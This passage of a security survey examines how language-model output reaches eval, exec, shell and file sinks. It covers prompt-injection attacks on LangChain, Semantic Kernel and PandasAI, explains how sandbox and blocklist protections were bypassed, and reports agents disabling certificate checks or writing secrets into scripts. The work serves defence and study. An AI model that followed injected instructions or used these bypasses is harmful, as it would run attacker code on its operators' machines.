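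These results are only indirect evidence about generated code. Thirteen of the 300 tasks involve code injection, and one open-source agent, EvoCUA-32B, caused the harm in 11 of them. Another 50 tasks use pop-up windows with misleading instructions, which are close to ordinary prompt injection. Many of the rest concern phishing sites, fraud or harassment. The Claude models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates. But a safeguard that judges danger mainly from the request has the same weakness when the danger comes from generated code.

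### Whether the distinction matters in practice

A sceptic could say this matters little, because real attacks start with injection anyway. The Auto-GPT attack began with hidden instructions, Microsoft's hotel-search demonstration with a malicious prompt, and the attack on NVIDIA's analytics workflow with a crafted request. All three would have failed at the first step if models reliably ignored such text. AutoJack needed no injection, but its agent wrote none of the code that ran, and the 2+2 cell is a constructed example. Practitioners seem to share the sceptic's priorities, since they put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list and improper output handling last.

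However, that ranking is weak evidence of what happens in practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This is plausible, but it also means that public records cannot show how often attacks start with injection or how often they happen without it.

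Flaws that let an agent's output cause harm can be fixed without solving prompt injection. Auto-GPT's maintainers closed both routes from the container to the host, although Positive Security saw no reliable fix for the injection itself. Microsoft fixed the hotel search by changing the framework, not the model. Each fix protects users whether an attacker has changed the model's goal or the model has copied dangerous text while doing its assigned task. OWASP says it is unclear whether there is any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. Its 2026 advice, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, is to assume that the model will eventually follow an outsider's instructions and to limit what its outputs can reach.

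Repairs of this kind and defences against injection do not replace each other. The simplified EchoLeak attack has no evaluating function to remove, and a sandbox that lets the agent send email would also let it send the stolen messages. If a developer responded to a hostile table cell by training the model to ignore instructions on web pages, the evaluating call would remain, and the next page could use it.

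## Applications that evaluate text supplied by the model

Some applications contain an evaluating call that their own developers put there. The application takes text from a model, places it in a string of code and runs the string inside its own process. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, describe the usual sequence in a web application:

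1. The user types a question on a web page.
2. The framework behind the page inserts the question into a prompt template for that kind of task.
3. The model returns code that should answer the question.
4. The framework runs the code and sends the result back to the page.

The design is attractive because a model may get a long calculation wrong but can usually write a line of Python that computes it correctly. Step 4 is dangerous because the model's code becomes part of the running application and gains all its privileges.

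Agents that people install on their own computers often evaluate text from the model too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined the source code of such agents, mainly OpenClaw. Every stage, from reading the model's reply to calling a tool, runs with the agent's full privileges on the machine, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one of them. They class a parser that evaluates an argument from the model as ordinary code injection. The flaw is worse here than in other software because the agent also has access to the shell, the files and the user's stored credentials.

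### LangChain's calculator

An early case comes from LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models. Its LLMMathChain component had a model turn a mathematical question into code and then ran the code. The flaw is CVE-2023-29374 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, lists it under LangChain version 0.0.131.

The attack needs a hostile prompt. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) use this flaw in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* to illustrate input that causes a model to generate something executable. The attacker can be a user of the application, in which case the victim is whoever runs the server. Alt and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical web application that solves complex mathematical problems by running a model's code. A user with a cleverly worded "problem" might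 get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

He and his colleagues collected 35 known flaws like the calculator's, in which a model's output reaches a dangerous operation. Of the 22 that involve code injection, 11 are in LangChain or its experimental package.

### A city name inside a filter

LangChain's component was meant to receive code from the model. Semantic Kernel's hotel search ran an attacker's code even though it was meant to receive only a city name.

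In the search, a filter first discarded every record for another city, and the framework then ranked the remaining hotels by how closely they matched the request. The filter was the evaluated one-line function, a Python lambda, and it contained the city's name in quotation marks.

Only quotation marks separated the name from the code around it, and the framework did not check whether the name itself contained one. An honest user searching for hotels in L'Aquila could have caused an error by accident. Python would read the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and try to interpret "Aquila" as code, and the search would fail. An attacker would choose a name in which the text after the quotation mark is valid code that does something useful to them.

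Microsoft explains that the framework's developers had foreseen the risk and added three protections:

- The text had to be a lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions.
- A validator parsed the text into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and rejected it if certain names appeared there. This blocklist included functions that evaluate text or open files.
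- The evaluation ran without Python's built-in functions, in case something slipped through.

The researchers got past all three. Requiring a lambda restricts only the outer form of the code, because the body of a lambda can be almost any expression. Removing the built-in functions takes away the easiest way to reach dangerous operations, but the operations still exist. Every Python value links to its type, and code can follow such links through the running program until it reaches something that can start other programs. The blocklist should have stopped this, but it lacked several of the names used along the way. The validator also checked only two kinds of syntax, so code could have used another kind to refer to a forbidden name, although the researchers did not need to.

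Microsoft concludes that blocklists are inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python. The repair has four layers:

| Layer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of syntax | Permits only safe constructs, such as comparisons, Boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values |
| Allowlist of functions | Permits calls only to functions known to be safe |
| Blocklist of attributes | Forbids the links that lead from a value to the hierarchy of types |
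| Restriction on names | Permits only the lambda's own parameter as a free-standing name |

Most of this works as an allowlist, so the validator now refuses unanticipated constructs. But all four layers check an expression, and Microsoft does not describe replacing the expression with something simpler. To find hotels in Paris, for example, a program can compare the city in each record with the word "Paris" without building any code. The maintainers may have kept a way to run filters because Semantic Kernel also accepts ones that its users write.

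In Microsoft's demonstration, a hostile prompt told the agent to call its hotel search with a malicious argument, and the Windows calculator opened on the machine running the agent. According to Microsoft, the attack requires a way to inject prompts and a search tool that uses the framework's in-memory store with default settings.

The official records of the flaw appeared about three months before Microsoft's detailed account of May 2026. GitHub's advisory, *GHSA-xjw9-4gw8-4rqx* (2026), came out on 19 February. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) confirms the affected versions and suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround. Microsoft (2026) added the flaw to its own list of security updates on 10 March. GitHub's advisory links to a code change that blocks dangerous attribute names, which corresponds to only one of the four layers Microsoft later described. Microsoft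 disclosed a separate flaw in Semantic Kernel's file transfers, which NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) classes as path traversal.

Installing the fixed version does not show whether someone had already exploited the flaw. Microsoft advises operators to check the machine itself for signs of compromise throughout the period when it ran a vulnerable version, such as a command line that the agent's process started for no clear reason. If they find any, they should replace every password and access token that the agent could reach.

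### An expression that has to be code

Langroid, another framework for building agents, includes an agent called LanceDocChatAgent. The model fills in a query plan, and one field of the plan holds a calculation to perform on a table. The agent evaluated this field with pandas, a Python library for tabular data. According to Ma and colleagues, an attacker could induce the agent to put a malicious expression in the field and so run commands on the host (CVE-2025-46725). As they describe it, the attack again depends on hostile input to the model.

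Langroid's developers had a harder problem than Microsoft's. A program can treat a city name entirely as plain text, because it should never be code. The calculation field would be useless if treated that way, since it is meant to contain an expression, so its developer has to decide which expressions count as calculations and refuse the rest.

### A whole program for each question

PandasAI, the open-source library from SinaptikAI used in the analytics workflow that NVIDIA examined, has a model write a whole Python program for each question. A useful answer may need loops, charts and several libraries, so a developer cannot easily write a short list of the constructs that a legitimate program will contain.

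PandasAI's sanitiser, its filter for dangerous operations, permitted the libraries that data analysis normally requires. Those libraries import other modules, some of which can do things the sanitiser was meant to prevent. NVIDIA's team used the permitted libraries to reach modules that were not permitted directly. NVIDIA regards the underlying difficulty as the use of fixed rules to check code that was new each time.

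One of NVIDIA's two published demonstrations attacked the full workflow with a hostile prompt. To make the model return the attacker's code, the prompt had to get past an instruction limiting the conversation to certain topics and still work after a step that extracted two values from the request.

In the other demonstration, the user asks a harmless question about the five countries with the highest sales. The researchers replace the model with a few lines of code that ignore the question and always return the same malicious program, which PandasAI runs. This shows that the sanitiser fails even when the request is harmless, because it checks only the code. It does not show that a real model would ever answer a sales question with such a program, so it does not demonstrate a compromise in which the agent's goal is unchanged. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function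 can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2024-12366, as exploitable by an attacker with access to the chat prompt.

The repair took several attempts. An outside researcher publicly reported the first problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. In July 2024 the maintainers released changes that stopped NVIDIA's original demonstration. The maintainers confirmed in November that those changes worked, but five days later NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration that bypassed the sanitiser again. The CVE record followed in February 2025.

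The maintainers then added two protections. The first, the Advanced Security Agent, uses a language model to check whether generated code is safe. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways past this check too, for much the same reason that they got past the sanitiser. The second is an extension that runs generated code in a container, away from the application. This sandbox restricts all code equally, so it does not have to recognise hostile code. However, the extension is optional and protects only the developers who install it.

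Liu, Deng and colleagues had doubted that sandboxes would suit such frameworks. They thought conventional ones were too large for lightweight applications and that strict limits might break a framework's features. NVIDIA acknowledges the operational overhead but considers the benefit far greater and calls isolation mandatory. PandasAI's history supports NVIDIA's view, since the library's sanitiser failed again after the maintainers had repaired it.

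He and colleagues found a similar weakness in AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI that runs Python code generated by a model. Its blocklist covered the best-known dangerous functions but omitted others that also write files. The researchers used an adversarial prompt to get the model to produce a script that passed the check and created a file on the host. They recommend a conservative allowlist or a sandbox.

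### Counting the flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues tried to find out how many recorded flaws depend on a model. They call a flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it only when a language model takes part in the attack chain. Many flaws in AI software do not qualify. For example, a crafted model file could run code while Transformers, a popular library for running models, was loading it, so the attack finished before any model produced text.

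The researchers searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components taken from Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 records. Five security researchers independently traced the path from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation and labelled each flaw, then resolved disagreements through discussion. They judged that 2,772 of the flaws were unrelated to language models and that another 75 were in model-related software but did not need a model's participation. The remaining 41, or 1.4% of the records, make up the LiLCVE dataset.

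| How the model's output causes harm | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The application runs generated code or evaluates a generated expression | 20 |
| A database runs a generated query | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool or supplies its arguments | 7 |
| The application displays the output as HTML, Markdown or other active content | 4 |
| A parser or dispatcher mishandles the output | 3 |

Evaluated code and expressions therefore account for almost half of the 41 flaws that need a model. Of these 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical. This share is higher than for model-related flaws that need no model and for conventional flaws, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the differences. They are 15.5% and 30.3% in the abstract, but 28.8% and 35.1% in the body.

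The small total partly reflects the method. The researchers left out any case without enough evidence that a model was necessary, and they covered only flaws from 2023 to 2025 in components on one bounty platform. CVE-2026-26030 came too late to be included. Vulnerability databases also record flaws in distributed software, so a script that an agent writes, runs and deletes would not appear in them, however dangerous.

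LiLCVE also gives no count of cases in which the model's intent was unchanged, because its definition depends on whether a model took part, not on whether the model had abandoned the user's task. Some of the 20 flaws might be exploitable through text that an agent copies while still pursuing that task, as the hotel search probably was, but the categories do not separate those from flaws that require a hijacked model.

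Official vulnerability records make it hard to tell whether a flaw involves text supplied by a model. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. It found no new kind of coding mistake, and the most common weakness was code injection, with 24 occurrences. The advisories have no field that indicates whether a model is involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to find out what each one did. MITRE's description of the Semantic Kernel flaw also leaves this out. It mentions remote code execution in a filter, but not that the dangerous text arrives through a model.

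### Coding agents as repairers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether coding agents could repair these flaws. They paired five repair systems, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. Each of the 20 configurations received a description of the flaw but no hint of how to fix it. A repair counted only if the software still built, no security test could exploit it, and its legitimate features still worked. The security tests replayed fixed examples of malicious model output instead of attacking a live model.

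On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model. This success rate, which the researchers call Pass@1, was 10.8 percentage points lower than the rate for the 75 related flaws that do not need one. Other differences between the groups, such as programming language or severity, might explain the gap. When the researchers adjusted for such factors one at a time, the odds of a successful repair were still only a little over half as high for flaws that need a model. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were 0.776 times as high, but the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. It is therefore plausible but not firmly established that these flaws are harder to repair, especially with only 41 of them.

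Flaws in evaluated code were among the easier ones to repair. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20, compared with 2 of the 7 flaws in generated queries. Ma and colleagues suggest that a call such as eval is easy to find and shows the agent where the repair belongs. However, developers' repairs for flaws that need a model were larger, changing a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the comparison group.

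The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but did not fully fix the vulnerability. Such patches made up 27.1% to 44.4% of failed attempts, depending on the repair system. Other patches fixed the vulnerability but broke a legitimate feature.

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, passed generated database queries directly to SQLite, so a malicious query could create files on the server. The coding agent tried to fix this with a filter that rejected queries containing certain keywords, but the filter also rejected harmless queries in which a column had a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the forbidden operation when a query attempts it, whatever words the query contains. The coding agent had made the same kind of mistake as the human developers of Semantic Kernel's first validator. Both looked for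 suspicious words in the text instead of restricting what the text could do.

### Tracing model output to sinks

Several research groups have built tools that automatically search application code for these flaws. LLMSmith, AgentFuzz and TaintP2X all look for a path from a model's output to a sink, but they use different methods to find it.

LLMSmith, the tool from Liu, Deng and colleagues, first searches a framework's source code for chains of function calls that lead from a function available to application developers to one that executes code. In LangChain, one chain begins with a function that creates an agent for questions about tables and ends, several calls later, at Python's exec. LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, and 13.7% of them were false alarms. The researchers then checked which chains an attacker could exploit, looked for public applications built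 on the vulnerable functions, and tested those with hostile prompts.

A chain in the source code does not prove that any prompt can trigger it. AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, introduced, deals with this by running the application. The technique is a form of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures. Ordinary fuzzers alter bytes at random, which is of little use against software that expects sentences. AgentFuzz works as follows:

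1. It finds the call chains that end in a sink.
2. A language model reads the names of the functions along a chain and writes a request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent with that request and measures how close the execution came to the sink, and how well the request matched the component's purpose.
4. It rewrites the most promising requests until one reaches the sink with text of the tester's choosing.

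One flaw it found was in a search tool that checked whether the user had permission to see a document. If the search text contained a certain label, the tool evaluated whatever followed it as code. A request that triggered the flaw looked like an ordinary search with an odd document name. Liu and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker is a malicious user who writes the prompt, so their results are not evidence of attacks that leave the agent's goal unchanged.

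TaintP2X, from He and colleagues, analyzes an application without running it. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through the program. Earlier tools of this type marked what users typed, whereas TaintP2X marks what the model returns. Its sources are 97 functions through which applications commonly call models, plus others written by the developers themselves, which a language model identifies. It searches forward from these sources and backward from 236 known sinks, and keeps the paths on which the two searches meet. A language model then discards paths where no outsider can influence the prompt or where the program cleans the text adequately on the way.

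| Tool | Software examined | Reported results | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks and 51 applications | 20 flaws in the frameworks; successful attacks on 17 applications | Developers confirmed 17 of the framework flaws; 13 have CVE numbers |
| AgentFuzz | 20 open-source agent applications | 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 applications | 23 have CVE numbers |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 open-source projects | 101 paths in 75 projects | Developers confirmed 7 flaws and fixed 5 |

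The results are not directly comparable, because AgentFuzz has already triggered the flaws it reports, which makes them stronger findings than the paths TaintP2X reports. In its full configuration, TaintP2X flagged 114 candidates, of which 36 were false alarms. Some of these occurred because the applications perform checks at run time, which a tool that reads source code can miss. He et al. reported 40 findings to developers. Some of the others were in test code or had little effect, and some projects had already published a warning.

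The paths still give a useful picture of where model output goes. Of the 101, 31 end in exec and 19 in eval, the two Python functions that run text as code, so about half lead to the mechanism behind the flaws in LangChain and Semantic Kernel. Another 15 lead to functions that open files. One of these was in gpt-engineer, a tool that edits code from a description of the user's goal. It was meant to keep the model's edits inside one folder, but it checked the file path before resolving it, so a file path could pass the check and still point outside the folder.

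He and colleagues also ran the three tools on their 35 known flaws. TaintP2X detected 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. TaintP2X was only slightly better than LLMSmith at finding evaluated code, detecting 18 of the 22 code-injection flaws to LLMSmith's 17. Its overall lead comes almost entirely from flaws involving database queries, files and network requests, which LLMSmith either could not analyse or failed to detect. AgentFuzz could analyse only 12 of the 35 cases, because it needs a complete application to run and many of the flaws are in frameworks. All three tools missed a code-injection flaw in LiteLLM, a library that gives developers one interface to many models.

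General-purpose scanners do much worse unless someone adapts them. Zhang and colleagues tested Semgrep and CodeQL on 217 published flaws in OpenClaw, which included missing permission checks and leaked credentials as well as code injection. With standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL detected 13.8%. With rules that the researchers wrote for agent software, based on earlier OpenClaw flaws, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. The new rules also produced so many false alarms on current code that people had to do substantial sorting by hand.

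A developer can run any of these tools before releasing an application, because the sink is already in the source code. They help much less with the script that totals the library table, because an agent writes it after the application is in use, so it is not in the repository that the tool reads. He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis struggles with code that a program generates while running.

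## Flaws in the scripts that agents write for themselves

In the strict case of compromise through generated code, the user asks for something harmless, the agent writes a script meant only to do it, and data that the script reads exploits a mistake in the script. The library table would be an example if one of its cells held a hostile expression.

The danger depends on how often agents make such mistakes and whether anyone reads the script before it runs. Researchers have often measured the security of generated code, but mostly for software that people keep.

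### Four weaknesses in one small task

Small changes to the library task could give the script any of four well-known weaknesses. The standard names come from MITRE's catalogue.

| What the script does | Standard name | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the text in a cell | Eval injection (CWE-95), a form of code injection (CWE-94) | Convert the text to a number and reject anything else |
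| Rebuilds program objects from a downloaded file | Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | Use a format or loader that can produce only plain data |
| Puts a file name from the page into a shell command | OS command injection (CWE-78) | Start the program directly and pass the name as a separate argument |
| Opens a document with an outdated library | Dependency on a vulnerable third-party component (CWE-1395) | Use a version in which the maintainers have fixed the known flaws |

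An agent might evaluate cells as code because this handles a cell containing 2+2. A script that needs to handle sums can instead split the text at the plus sign, convert each part to a number and add them. This takes a few more lines, but the script can never do anything except addition.

For the second weakness, suppose the page offers the table as a pickle file, a format in which Python programs save objects that another program can later rebuild. Rebuilding an object can involve calling functions that the file specifies, so whoever made the file can choose code that runs on the reader's machine. *STELP* (2026), which proposes a safer way to run generated Python, uses loading a user's pickle data as its example of this weakness. JSON and CSV files avoid the problem because they hold only data such as numbers and text.

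YAML, a text format that programmers often use for settings, looks just as harmless, but its safety depends on the loader that reads it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the import feature of a Java application, and the specification required it to parse each file in an uploaded archive as YAML. It used the YAML library's default loader, which builds whatever kind of object the file names. Kimi-K3 expanded its own checks from 27 to 33 after finding a bug, and its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader for the same files and passed both sets.

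Command injection could arise if the page linked to one file per county and the agent converted each file with a command-line program. An unsafe script builds the command as a single line of text that includes the file name. If a file has a harmless name like "Tyne & Wear.csv", the shell treats the ampersand as the end of one command and tries to run "Wear.csv" as another. Whoever names the files can therefore influence which commands run. A safe script passes the program and its arguments to the operating system as a list, without using a shell, so the whole file name is treated as a single argument.

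An outdated library is harder to spot because the script may contain no mistake. Suppose the counts are in a PDF, and the script correctly calls a library to read it. If the installed version of that library has a known flaw, an attacker could use a specially made PDF to take over the process. To find the flaw, someone would have to compare the installed version with published security notices, and a test that grades only the model's code would miss it.

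### How often models write such flaws

In 2026, researchers tested single functions, single-file programs and whole applications. None of the tests described here had an agent write a script for a user's task, run it on hostile data and discard it.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, come closest to testing the scripts agents write for themselves, because they tested short pieces of code written without a surrounding project. They had each of 32 models attempt each of 119 functions 100 times, without mentioning security in the prompts, and ran the code against inputs designed to trigger a particular weakness. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every task involved an operation with some security risk, so the share would probably be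 lower for everyday scripts, many of which do nothing risky.

In all seven model families, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. But the improvement was uneven, and two of the setbacks involved weaknesses in the table above. Eval injection had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code but returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. DeepSeek's newest models wrote insecure deserialization code in almost every attempt that worked.

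The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were also less secure than earlier models on a task that involved searching text. Earlier models looked for the exact words, while the newest ones treated the search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. This makes the search more capable, but it lets an outsider supply a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match. Evaluating a cell rather than parsing it involves the same tradeoff between capability and security.

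The design of libraries also affects what models write. In one task, models had to check the signature on a login token. Their working code was insecure 73% of the time in Go but only 4% of the time in Python. The Python library decodes a token only if the programmer names the signing algorithm, so almost every Python attempt named one. Library authors can therefore make generated code safer by making the dangerous option harder to choose by accident.

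*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 101 tasks that involve activities such as running shell commands, reading files and fetching data. Each task asks for a complete program in one Python file, the form many throwaway scripts take. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B, wrote working programs for 57.4% and 72.3% of the tasks, respectively. But only 9.9% and 5.0% of their programs got no warning from Bandit, which scans Python code for risky patterns, and just 3.0% and 2.0% both worked and got no warning.

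These figures are a poor guide to how often agents write insecure scripts. The researchers deliberately kept tasks for which GPT-4o-mini had written code that triggered a warning, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. Some warnings may also concern minor problems, such as a network request with no time limit. Neither tested model is close to the current frontier. The more useful finding is that ordinary requests easily led to risky code. Only 4 of the 101 tasks needed rewording to encourage risky choices. Four weaknesses, including command injection and unsafe deserialization, made up 61% of the warnings.

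Wu and colleagues tested how securely agents write lasting software, using 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent had to fill in a function, write whole files or rebuild much of a project from a specification that did not mention security. The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure most often, in 25.1% of tasks. The researchers favoured vulnerabilities that were in large projects and complicated to fix, so the agents would probably do better on typical work.

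About a third of attempts avoided OS command injection, by passing arguments as a list, but almost none avoided code injection, which is the flaw in the library script. Wu and colleagues also found that code for a single function was no more secure than code for a whole project. They suggest that the existing code around a gap may lead an agent to reproduce the original mistake. A throwaway script has no surrounding code, so this result may not apply to it.

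Other measurements also concern code that people intend to keep, or don't separate it from throwaway code. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models on writing Chrome extensions and found vulnerabilities in 18% to 50% of the extensions, depending on the model. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tracked more than 100 models for a year. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the pass rate on Veracode's tests had stopped rising. By October, Claude and GPT-6 models led the rankings, according to *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

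### What agents did during setup tasks

Benchmarks of this kind grade finished code. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, instead examined what an agent did while it worked, including commands that nobody would normally keep. They ran OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 93 software setup tasks, such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. They repeated the tasks with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet.

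A trajectory is the full sequence of actions in one attempt at a task. The researchers collected 455 trajectories with about 12,500 actions, and had GPT-4o label each action as secure or insecure. It flagged at least one action in 94 trajectories, or 21%. The share ranged from 16% for agents running GPT-4o to 27% for agents running Claude 4 Sonnet. Only 1.8% of individual actions were flagged, but the share of trajectories is higher because each one contains many actions and is counted if any of them is flagged.

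| Class of insecure action | Example | Flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | Writing a database password into a script | 153 |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | Letting every account on the machine change a file | 45 |
| Download of code without integrity check (CWE-494) | Fetching an installation script and running it immediately | 17 |
| Protection mechanism failure (CWE-693) | Turning off the check of a server's identity | 11 |
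| Other | | 2 |

Very little of this concerns hostile data. The detector's instructions listed command injection as a reason to flag an action, but 226 of the 228 flagged actions fall into the four named classes. The study is good evidence that these agents took insecure shortcuts when nobody was attacking them. It gives almost no information about how often they wrote scripts like the one in the library example.

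The 21% figure also depends on the quality of the detector. Kozak and colleagues tested it on 500 hand-labelled actions, 18 of them insecure. It found 11 of the 18 (61.11% recall) and flagged no secure actions (100% precision). Its accuracy of 98.6% is only slightly higher than the 96.4% it would have scored by labelling every action secure.

If the detector had the same recall on all the trajectories, its 228 flags would correspond to about 373 insecure actions. The share of affected trajectories would not rise as sharply, because a missed action changes nothing if the detector caught another in the same trajectory. If every affected trajectory had exactly one insecure action, the true share would be

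$$\frac{20.66\%}{0.6111} \approx 34\%$$

The flagged trajectories averaged 2.4 flagged actions each, so the true share is probably below 34% if the misses occur at random.

This correction is rough because there were only 18 insecure actions to find, so the real recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The researchers also tuned the detector on the same 500 actions, so its recall and precision may both be worse on new ones. They say most of the missed actions were ambiguous and could be acceptable in a test environment. The true figure could therefore be nearer to 21% or 34%, depending partly on how strictly one judges actions on a temporary machine.

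### Packages that a script installs

A script can also bring in hostile code without reading any hostile data. Scripts often rely on packages, which are collections of code that other people have published, and an agent may install one in the middle of a task. If an attacker controls that package, installing it puts the attacker's code on the machine.

If a script doesn't pin a package, meaning request one exact version, the installer normally fetches a recent version, which could be one that an attacker published after taking over the maintainer's account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that a script can carry its own list of dependencies, and that running it may install their current versions without telling the user. Pinning prevents unexpected versions from being installed, but the library becomes outdated if nobody updates the pin. The safest choice is an exact version that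 is also recent, but a model may not know which one that is because its training data stops at an earlier date.

When an agent runs installation commands itself, no person reads them first, which also removes a weak but useful safeguard. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that agents notice suspicious package names much more often than suspicious sources.

Sometimes a model generates a plausible name for a package that does not exist, and the installation usually fails. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. If an attacker has registered the name, the same command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

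Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

| Model | Invented names, as a share of package mentions |
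|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The clearest improvement is among leading open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in this group, now performs about as well as its commercial competitors. Commercial models show little sign of progress, since GPT-4 Turbo already had a rate of 3.59% in the earlier study. The newer figures may look better than they should because Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm, such as correct code in which a package's import name differs from its registered name. This lowered each rate by about a fifth. With his earlier method, the rates ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%, a range that includes the old commercial average.

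Small models probably invent package names more often than large ones, which matters for agents that run entirely on a user's own computer, because they often have to use small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, chosen because earlier research had found this pattern. Adding information from the package registry to the prompt lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and programming language.

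Attackers do not seem to have exploited these names on a large scale. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov collected, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The others may belong to attackers, or to researchers reserving the names to protect people. At least 23 other names the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed. Of the invented names, 104 came from all five models, so registering just one of them could let an attacker reach users of several companies' products.

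Churilov tested models that could not look anything up. An agent can search the registry before installing a package, or find the right name after an installation fails, so it might use wrong names much less often. But checking that a name exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it.

### Why throwaway scripts get less review

When a team maintains software, there are usually several chances to catch a mistake. A colleague may read the change, automated tools may scan the repository, and users may report problems for years afterwards. A script that an agent writes to add up one column may get none of these checks, because the agent can write, run and delete it in less time than a person would need to read it.

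The user often has no reason to read the script. When they ask for a summary, the script is only a step towards it, and some products don't show such steps by default. Wu and colleagues observe that even when people ask for a program, they check whether it works and rarely inspect the code. Approving each command does not help much if the user cannot tell a safe way of loading a file from an unsafe one.

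A throwaway script's short life also gives it some protection. Attackers can keep probing a public website until they succeed because its flaws persist, whereas a throwaway script may run only once, on one page, and the attacker who prepared that page never sees the script. The attacker has to guess which mistake it will contain, and the next agent may write a different script. This makes an attack on a particular user less reliable, but it protects less against an attacker who puts hostile data where many agents will read it and needs only a few of them to make the expected mistake.

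### The search for a public case

A search of the web and research preprints in December 2026 found no public incident or CVE that meets the strict definition. The search was brief and did not check the vulnerability databases entry by entry, so it may have missed one.

Published attacks that look similar usually involve prompt injection. Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, for example, showed that when a user asks an agent to check an untrusted library for security problems, an attacker could run commands on the user's machine. The user's request was harmless, but the attack relied on instructions hidden in the material the agent read.

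*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It examines skills for flaws that let an agent's input reach a command or executed code without an effective check. Automated analysis flagged 848 skills, 1.74% of those examined, and further review confirmed an exploitable path in 315, mostly through command injection. Skills are lasting software, so most of these flaws are not in throwaway code. In live trials of one skill, however, the flaw was in a shell command that the agent had just written. The command contained outside text, and the agent's shell treated part of that text as another command before any of the skill's code ran. These were researchers' trials, though, and at least one of the other confirmed attacks began with an instruction hidden in a book's text.

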